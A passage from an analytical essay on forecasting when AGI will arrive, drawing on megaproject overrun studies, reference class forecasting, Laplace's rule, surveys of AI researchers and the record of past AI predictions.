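Better evidence would come from comparing published estimates with what the same planners expected in private, or comparing estimates that affect a project's approval with estimates that don't. Most American highway money goes to states by formula, so they have less to gain from a low estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest this may be why roads overrun less than railways, but roads are also simpler to build.

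The rejected bids would show whether there was a winner's curse. If the winner's curse were the only cause of overruns, the average of all the bids would match the final cost, and overruns would grow with the number of bidders. To measure the effect of changes in scope, an engineer could work out what the original design would have cost at completion.

*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) reports that Peter Love, a construction researcher, attributes overruns more to changes in scope than to psychology. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after its first estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave out safety work they know they will need, so that the project looks cheap. If so, a change in scope can result from a deliberately low first estimate.

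An early date for AGI can have the same four causes. A company head may be optimistic or may need to raise money, journalists may have picked the boldest of many forecasts, or the speaker may mean something easier by "AGI" than the listener does.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

In a 1967 book on development projects, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that underestimating a project's difficulties could be useful, because planners underestimate their own ingenuity even more. In his account, they start projects they would have rejected if they had foreseen the trouble, then find solutions that make the project as good as they had hoped or better. Hirschman called this the hiding hand, because it hides the difficulties until it is too late to turn back.

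Hirschman had studied only 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested his idea on 2,062 in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). If he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs do. Instead, costs averaged 39% above the estimate and benefits 10% below it. Only 327 of the projects had figures for both, and 22% of these fit Hirschman's pattern. One that did was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% above the forecast and benefits 90% above.

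Comparing percentages can mislead, though. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200. If costs rise by 40% and benefits by 30%, the net gain grows from 100 to 120, but the project still counts against Hirschman in the test. His claim still fails as a general rule, because benefits fell short on average.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein also measured benefits by how much people used the project in its first year, which could miss later gains. They reply that projects that did poorly in their first year usually did poorly in later years too.

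Lavagnon Ika got the opposite result when he asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory. He found that the hiding hand was four times as common as the combination of higher costs and lower benefits. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember their projects as more successful than they were, and that Ika counted four of the seven points on his scale as success. Both objections are fair, and project accounts are better evidence than supervisors' memories.

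Forecasters of AI can make the mistake that Hirschman attributed to planners. They can easily list today's obstacles, but not solutions that haven't been found yet. If they base a forecast on the obstacles alone, the date they predict will tend to be too late.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), planners choose a group of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and then compare the new project with that distribution.

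Suppose a city estimates that hosting the Olympic Games will cost $5 billion. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists the cost overruns of 22 Games held between 1968 and 2022, which can serve as the reference class. The overruns range from 2%, for Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018, to 720%, for Montreal in 1976. The median is 123%, so a budget of $5 billion × 2.23, or about $11.2 billion, would have an even chance of being enough.

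A more cautious city would choose a higher point in the distribution. Eighteen of the 22 Games overran by 277% or less, so a budget of about $18.9 billion leaves a 4 in 22, or 18%, risk of exceeding it. Finally, the city asks whether it has evidence that its own Games will be riskier or safer than the others. Under this method, the city assumes the risk is the same if it has no such evidence.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If the city uses only the 12 Games since 2000, the median overrun is 78% and the first budget falls to $8.9 billion.

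British transport planners must add a correction of this kind to their estimates, according to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). For a railway estimated at £4 billion, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) adds £1.6 billion to leave a 50% risk of overrun, or £2.7 billion to leave a 10% risk. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues warn that fixed corrections encourage cheating. If contractors know that officials will add 25%, they can understate the cost by 20%, and the correction then only brings the figure back to their original estimate.

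Few studies have directly tested the accuracy of reference class forecasting. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) asserts that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate, but acknowledges that it can miss unprecedented outcomes. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with common alternatives on real project data and found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

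Correcting budgets for past overruns can make them less accurate, as it would have for the Olympics. If planners had raised the budgets of the 12 Games since 2000 by 166%, the median overrun of the ten earlier Games, ten of the 12 corrected budgets would have been too high. The average miss would have been 113% of the original budget, compared with 105% without the correction. Measured as a factor, the typical miss would have fallen slightly, from 1.8 times to 1.7. Overruns had become smaller, so the earlier Games were a poor guide to the later ones.

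### Markets on other people's goals

In reference class forecasting, planners look at their project as an outsider would. In the 1994 experiments, observers predicted later finishes than the students doing the work. A crowd of outsiders rewarded for accuracy might do even better.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that anyone can post. In each market, someone had asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. A market's price is the probability that the traders collectively give to "yes".

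In markets about personal goals, the final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the answers were "yes". In markets about outside events, such as elections, the gap was 0.9 points. The difference was clearest when the outcome was in doubt. About 39% of personal goals priced at 50% came true, compared with 47% of outside events at the same price.

The gap also appeared in markets where the people who set the goals never traded, so their bets on themselves didn't cause it. Nearly all markets opened at 50%. On the first day, observers moved the prices of outside events down by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen, but moved those of personal goals down by only 0.8. Observers were more sceptical about outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, and these were not overpriced.

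Observers may have lacked a good reference class or wanted the person doing the work to succeed. Traders who had dealt with the person before didn't choose the winning side more often than strangers did, so friendship probably wasn't the main cause. Much of the correction came late and from the person, who knew how the work was going.

Chen and colleagues had no record of the probabilities that people privately gave their own goals, so the observers could have been too optimistic but still less optimistic than the people who set the goals. The markets were also small, typically with nine observers. But they show that outsiders don't automatically take an outside view. A trader who sees only the goal has much the same information as someone who reads a company's announcement that it will build AGI by 2028.

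### Which past cases resemble AI

Forecasters can still use past records when a project has no natural reference class. No one has run a commercial fusion plant, so planners of Britain's STEP fusion programme combine records from nuclear fission, space missions, large scientific facilities and transport projects. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) acknowledges that the risks may not carry over from one field to another, but calls this the only practical way to correct estimates using evidence.

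AI forecasters could use project records too. Suppose we treat Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for an automated coder as a project deadline, about two and a quarter years away when he gave it. A 40% overrun, the average for railways, would move it to mid-2029. A 233% overrun, the average for nuclear waste storage, would move it to late 2033. The automated coder would arrive as late as 2050 only if the wait were more than ten times as long as he expected.

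This calculation treats cost overruns as delays and a whole field as a single project, so we can't use it to predict when an automated coder will arrive. But it suggests that a planning fallacy of the usual size is too small to explain the gap between forecasts of 2028 and 2050. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as different milestones or different ideas of what AI still lacks.

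Forecasters who use project records still have to choose which kind of project to compare AGI with. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the small overruns of solar farms to their design, which repeats one simple part many times, whereas nuclear plants are mostly built to order. Someone who thinks AGI mainly needs more chips might compare it with a solar farm, and someone who thinks it needs several new ideas might compare it with a nuclear plant. Each person's choice would reflect a view about AI that they already held.

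### Laplace's rule, by years and by computing power

Another approach is to use only AI's own record of not having produced AGI yet. Tom Davidson did this in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, starting from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the first trial every chance from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After n failures, the rule gives:

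chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI became a named field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without AGI. The rule gives 1 ÷ 72, or about 1.4%, for the next year, and 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%, for the next ten. (The second figure is less than ten times the first because each further failure lowers the estimate.)

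Davidson didn't accept the rule as it stands, because it is far too optimistic at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, p, which changes the second formula to:

m ÷ (n + m + 1/p − 1)

The chance for the next ten years falls from 12% to 5.6% if p is 1 in 100, and to 2.6% if p is 1 in 300, the figure Davidson favoured. To choose p, he considered how often other efforts had succeeded, such as serious fields' attempts to build ambitious technologies and attempts to prove famous mathematical conjectures. Choosing p therefore raises the reference class problem again.

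The unit of time also matters. AI research has not progressed at a constant rate, and a decade in which computing power grows a hundred-thousandfold may offer more chances of success than one in which it grows little. Davidson therefore also counted growth in research effort and in computing power. To see the effect on Laplace's original rule, suppose, in round numbers, that the computing power behind the largest AI systems has grown by a factor of 10²⁰ since 1956, and that each tenfold increase counts as one trial.

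| Unit | Past trials | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Tenfold increases, fast growth | 20 | 5 | 19% |
| Tenfold increases, slow growth | 20 | 2 | 9% |

If each calculation counted as a trial instead, fast growth in computing would give a chance above 99.99%, because almost all the computing ever done would happen in the next ten years. Few people would believe that figure, but Laplace's rule allows it. Choosing the unit requires a theory of what drives AI progress, and models based on computing power spell out such a theory in detail.

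Davidson combined several versions and gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He meant this as a starting point for someone who knows little about AI beyond how long people have worked on it and how much effort they have put in. A forecaster should adjust it for newer evidence, such as what AI systems can now do.

### What counts as an outside view

People might call Davidson's calculation an outside view because it ignores how AI systems work. They might also use the term for a trend line, an average of experts' opinions, or a feeling that AGI soon sounds too strange to be true. Kokotajlo wanted to replace the term in 2021 because, he argued, it had come to cover many methods with little in common, including extrapolating trends, correcting for a suspected bias and deferring to other people.

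Kokotajlo's main worry was that people use one method's good reputation to support a different method. A forecaster who says that "the outside view" favours a late date for AGI may seem to be relying on decades of project records, when they are relying only on a sense that bold predictions usually fail. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, so that others could ask how well it works.

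The evidence here supports him. Studies of overruns test what happens when planners compare a project with many similar finished ones. They don't test Laplace's rule, and they give no reason to distrust a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. Forecasters who want an outside view of AI in the original sense could count how many past predictions about AI came true on time.

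## Surveys of AI researchers

Averaging experts' opinions is another method that people call an outside view. The result depends on who answers and how the question describes the milestone, so two surveys can give very different dates even if everyone involved agrees about the future of AI. Researchers can test how much the wording matters by asking similar groups differently worded questions.

### The AI Impacts surveys

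AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. In 2023 it wrote to everyone from six such venues whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded, a rate of about 15%. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI's dangers would have no special reason to reply. Respondents received about $50, and each saw a randomly selected set of questions.

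The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, not when companies will adopt it, and they assume scientific progress continues without major disruption. A second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the point at which machines could do every occupation's work better and more cheaply than people.

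*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results for 2023 and compares them with those for 2022. AI Impacts collected the answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on that survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The table gives the years in which the researchers' combined probability reached 50%.

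| Survey | Researchers | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey (Portfolio gives 2059), then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, which may explain much of the change. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues instead of two in 2023, so part of the change could come from asking different people. The larger group gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, which is some evidence that the added researchers weren't very different.

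The newest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The HLMI date had moved earlier in each of the last two surveys, so researchers asked in September 2026 might well have named a year before 2042.

### How the answers become one curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail of late dates, to each respondent's three points. It then averages the curves, and the headline year is the year when the average reaches 50%.

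Suppose half of the researchers give HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline year is 2040, even though no researcher gives a 50% chance by then. The headline year would also be 2040 if every researcher gave a 50% chance. The headline year alone therefore doesn't show whether researchers are all uncertain or are confident and disagree with each other.

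Grace lists disagreement among the AI Impacts respondents as one of the survey's weaknesses. Their predictions vary so widely, Grace points out, that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, though the group's average could still be good. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for Adamczewski's reanalysis, so readers can try other ways of combining the answers.

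### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 the researchers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, a gap that is hard to defend. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

AI Impacts randomly chose which of the two milestones each person would date, so no individual needs to have contradicted themselves. The result resembles the Istanbul experiment, in which separate groups of forecasters gave a detailed event a higher probability than the simpler event it included. Because the assignment was random, it is very unlikely that the researchers who dated HLMI had a different view of AI from those who dated FAOL. Most of the 69-year gap must come from the questions, and at least one of the two dates badly misrepresents what researchers expect.

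According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and questions may contribute. One possible reason is that people who dated FAOL had first considered particular occupations, including their own. "Every task" is abstract and may make an AI researcher think of benchmark tasks, while "every occupation" includes surgeons and plumbers. Support theory would predict a similar effect, since naming the parts of a possibility brings more obstacles to mind.

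The gap is also much smaller at the early end of the curves. The 2024 preprint of the 2023 results gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, ten years apart. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers for probabilities, but only for dates within the next 50 years, and 2116 was 93 years away. The rest of each person's curve is extrapolated, which probably accounts for some of the 69-year gap.

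Some of the original answers were probably also rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) were 50, 100 and 200 years. People who had worked through the obstacles in detail would be unlikely to arrive at such round numbers.

Other surveys use the name HLMI for something easier to achieve. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Under that definition, it would be reasonable to expect FAOL decades after HLMI, because FAOL requires machines to outperform human workers in every profession, rather than match typical workers in most. Sarma and colleagues quote this older definition when they describe AI Impacts' 69-year gap,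 which makes the gap look more reasonable than it is.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varies how it asks for forecasts. It asks some respondents for the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, and others how likely it is to arrive within set numbers of years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Each respondent gets the same framing throughout, to avoid confusion.

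Answers under both framings are points on the same curve, so they should agree on average. In practice, people asked for a probability tend to give later forecasts than people asked for a year. For example, a researcher asked for a year might say that HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 25 years. A colleague with the same knowledge and beliefs, asked about set dates, might give it a 20% chance within 20 years and a 45% chance within 40, which puts her median more than 40 years away.

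Nobody has established why this happens. People may avoid high probabilities, as Yudkowsky suggested when he criticised multi-step forecasts, which would make their answers pass 50% at a later date. Respondents may also take the dates in the question as a guide to what range of answers is sensible.

AI Impacts combines the two framings, so its headline years fall between those each framing would give alone. News coverage of forecasts rarely accounts for the difference. Interviewers usually ask the head of a company when AGI will arrive, whereas a government planning for 2030 needs to know how likely it is by then.

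### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for new forecasts every month. Its experts include AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes the aim as finding out what these groups believe about AI and why.

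The panel's AGI forecasts come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI by the institute's standard, an AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

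The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

We can roughly remove the assumption that AGI arrives this century by multiplying each probability by the 80% chance that it does. The 50% chance of arrival by 2050 then becomes 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts the 50% point at about 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

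These dates are surprisingly late compared with the HLMI dates. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so it is in most respects the harder milestone. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put it at 2042, more than a decade before the LEAP experts' overall date for AGI, and they answered 16 months earlier. The difference in definitions should make the HLMI date later, so it can't explain the gap. The gap could come from the different kinds of expert, the HLMI question's assumption that nothing disrupts science, or the need for panelists to notice and agree that AGI has arrived. Framing effects as large as those in the AI Impacts surveys could easily account for it too, since the same AI researchers' date for FAOL was 2098.

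Because the panel's members answer repeatedly, the institute can also measure how individuals change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Both groups had seen the same nine months of AI progress, but the superforecasters could also have read the experts' first answers and moved towards them.

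### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP's AGI question is about what panelists will agree on, which is practical because nobody has a test that could settle when AI outperforms the best tenth of lawyers or architects at nine tenths of their tasks. But the panel might call a system AGI too early, or keep refusing to after it has met the definition. The 80% therefore reflects panelists' guesses about their colleagues as well as about AI.

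The same approach led to a dispute over another question. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of LEAP panelists would say the real world was closest to each. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as if the experts had given rapid progress a 23% chance.

A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree on it, and otherwise expects nobody to choose the rapid scenario. Both will predict a 23% share for the rapid scenario, although only the second thinks rapid progress is possible.

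A blogger called titotal helped expose the error and later published a full account of it. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. The report now describes the figure as the average expert's forecast of how many panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording also makes clear that a panelist could choose that scenario as the closest of the three even if several of its predictions had failed.

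The AGI question avoids the main problem because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree. The answer is a real probability, though of agreement among panelists and not directly of a technology. The distinction matters in public debate because someone could easily quote "23% for rapid progress by 2030" as expert support for a story like the AI 2027 scenario.

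### Who answers

A large sample can still mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group, 5%. Interest in the subject is unlikely to be why these respondents took part.

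That check concerns the risk of disaster and shows less about dates. A researcher who expects AI to advance quickly may be more willing to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about its future. But AI Impacts found a bias in the other direction. People who did their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than others. Correcting for this difference alone would make the headline date slightly earlier.

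Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts draws its sample from published authors, while these companies publish less and less at the venues it uses. If the missing researchers should make up a tenth of the sample and would each give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, adding them would raise the combined probability for that year from 50% to 54%. In the 2023 results, the probability rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047. At that rate, even this rather extreme assumption would only move the date for a 50% chance from 2042 to about 2040, well after Kokotajlo's 2028.

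Sarma and colleagues warn that AI surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, because such people are more likely to study AI. If this effect were large, capable forecasters from outside the field would probably give later dates, but the median AGI date from the superforecasters in LEAP is three years earlier than the experts'. On the more concrete question of when an AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the superforecasters gave 2028 and the experts gave 2030. The public's median was 2037, but the public was not chosen for knowledge or accuracy. The comparison with superforecasters isn't decisive, because they may get their views on AI largely from people in the field.

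An open survey attracts a much narrower group. The AI Futures Project invites anyone to predict the coming year's AI progress on its website, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that earlier participants had a median of 2030 for HLMI. The survey's definition of HLMI covers only cognitive tasks, which makes an earlier date more reasonable. But people who find and complete a survey by the group behind *AI 2027* are also likely to find short timelines plausible already, and nobody can tell from the median how much the definition and the choice of participants each contribute to the early date.

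Selection is strongest among the heads of AI companies. Someone who thought AGI was 50 years away would have little reason to found a company to build it, so founders may sincerely believe in early dates without having better evidence than other people. Predicting an early date also helps them attract investors and staff, and they may never face consequences for being a few years wrong. According to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the leaders of the big AI companies.

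Employees have mixed incentives as well. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research began publishing interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the dangers of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews aren't a substitute for a survey of company staff.

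Academics can be biased too. A professor who predicts AGI by an early date may look foolish to colleagues if it doesn't arrive, while a late date will probably not be tested before the professor retires. Someone who has spent years on a different approach to AI may also find it hard to believe that the dominant one will succeed. Company staff and academics could each dismiss the other's dates as self-serving, but we can't tell which dates are right from the incentives behind them.

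### Disagreement about the same question

Different definitions of AGI don't fully explain the disagreement, because researchers given the same definition still disagree. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, loosely defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% thought that AGI already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought nobody can build it.

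The sample is small, and nothing suggests that it represents the field. Researchers who have seen the same AI systems can also disagree about what counts as "a wide range" in the definition, so part of their disagreement is still about wording.

In LEAP, experts also estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize for a correct solution. This question leaves less room for interpretation, because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a problem has been solved, though people could still argue about what counts as substantial help. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave at most 30%. Those figures correspond to odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 0.43 to 1 in favour, so the higher odds are about ten times the lower.

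This gap is about as large as the one between the two people who started at 50% and 10% and interpreted each new AI result in the same way. Different but reasonable priors could explain a disagreement of that size. So could private knowledge, since a mathematician who uses AI every day has seen things that an economist hasn't. The survey answers alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Different expectations for the next year don't fully explain the disagreement about timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on questions about 2025. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about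 how much the world will change once AI systems do well on benchmarks.

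## How past AI forecasts turned out

One year of results couldn't show whether Lifland's or Erdil's forecast was better, but people have been predicting when AI will reach various milestones since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Some forecasts were too early and others too late. Early researchers expected human-level AI far too soon, and some companies did the same with driverless cars. But in 2022, forecasters expected AI to improve at written tests much more slowly than it did.

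### The early promises

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong et al.) includes the workshop among five case studies that illustrate, among other things, how overconfident experts tend to be.

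Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of the famous predictions to their original sources. A prediction of "a significant advance" is too vague to score, but Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made a more specific one. In a 1957 talk, he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

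Simon also wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual and face-to-face work. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs, so this expectation doesn't weaken the claim much. Either way, the twenty years ended in the 1980s.

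The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would cause explosive growth in science by 1978. By 1970, eight years later, he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date.

Some of the best-known quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

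Less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* lists the 63 answers: one person chose 10 years, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. Grace's *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) points out that only about a quarter of these answers had proved wrong by then. The 50-year answers have since run out too, but the answers of more than 50 years, the largest group, still haven't been proved wrong.

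The famous promises make the field look more optimistic than it was. People remember bold statements, and people with something exciting to say are more likely to make public predictions. AI Impacts (2015) compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later. The comparison was rough, however, and only about half of the surveys showed the difference.

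Muehlhauser also disputes the idea that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI and failed. In his reading, this optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Someone who discounts today's forecasts because "AI has always been overhyped" is therefore relying mainly on one early episode.

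### Always twenty years away

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 dated predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. Because the two groups looked so similar, they concluded that experts had shown no special skill.

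That conclusion depended on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had taken to identify experts recorded how each prediction was made. It marked predictions that relied on expert authority and gave no further argument. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

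| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

In every group except the last, Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict that AI was 10 to 25 years away, though he called the data incredibly sparse. The pattern is strongest among people who work specifically on AGI, who probably chose that work because they expected it to succeed soon.

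Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably contained the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that this doesn't follow, because failed predictions will usually be shorter than the rest, since the long ones haven't had time to fail. For example, if three people in 1990 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2012. Those two averaged 15 years, while all three averaged 20.

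A forecaster could reasonably predict every year that AI is 20 years away. If AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median is always 20 years away, however long people have waited. But someone who believed this in 1956 should have expected only about a 9% chance that the next 70 years would pass without AI. After such a long wait, they should suspect that 3.4% was too high, much as the estimate from Laplace's rule falls after each failure.

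Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They estimated the remaining lifespan of the people behind 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that AI is harder to forecast if it needs new ideas as well as steady work. People can estimate steady work fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Simon and Minsky seem to have thought that most of the necessary ideas already existed. A planner who leaves out a step will be too optimistic, but the students who missed their essay dates knew what an essay involved and neglected their own past record. The early AI researchers had no comparable record, and they were wrong mainly because they didn't know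 how hard the problem was.

### Driverless cars

Promises of driverless cars fit the planning fallacy better, because company heads were predicting their own projects. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Tesla started a small paid service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

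Even if we count that small service as success, it took about 74 months from the 2019 promise instead of the 20 that remained until the end of 2020. The overrun is about 270%, larger than the average for any type of project in Flyvbjerg's table, though those figures are for costs. The planning fallacy probably doesn't explain all of it, because Musk also had customers and investors to impress.

Launch dates for driverless cars are easy to misjudge because most of the work comes after the technology seems nearly finished. A car that needs human help on one trip in 100 can give an impressive demonstration, but a company running 10,000 trips a day would have to provide that help 100 times a day. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and later expanded to other cities.

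Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 people who each made an AI prediction that didn't come true by its deadline. Cars feature heavily here too. Twelve of the predictions date from 2016 to 2025, and most of those were about cars, jobs, AI agents or AGI. But Keenable selected failures, so the list can't show how often such predictions fail, or whether predictions about cars fail more often than those about benchmarks.

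### The 2022 tournament

To measure a typical error, researchers need to write down forecasts before anyone knows which will fail. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with rewards both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. (The discussions did little to bring their opinions together.)

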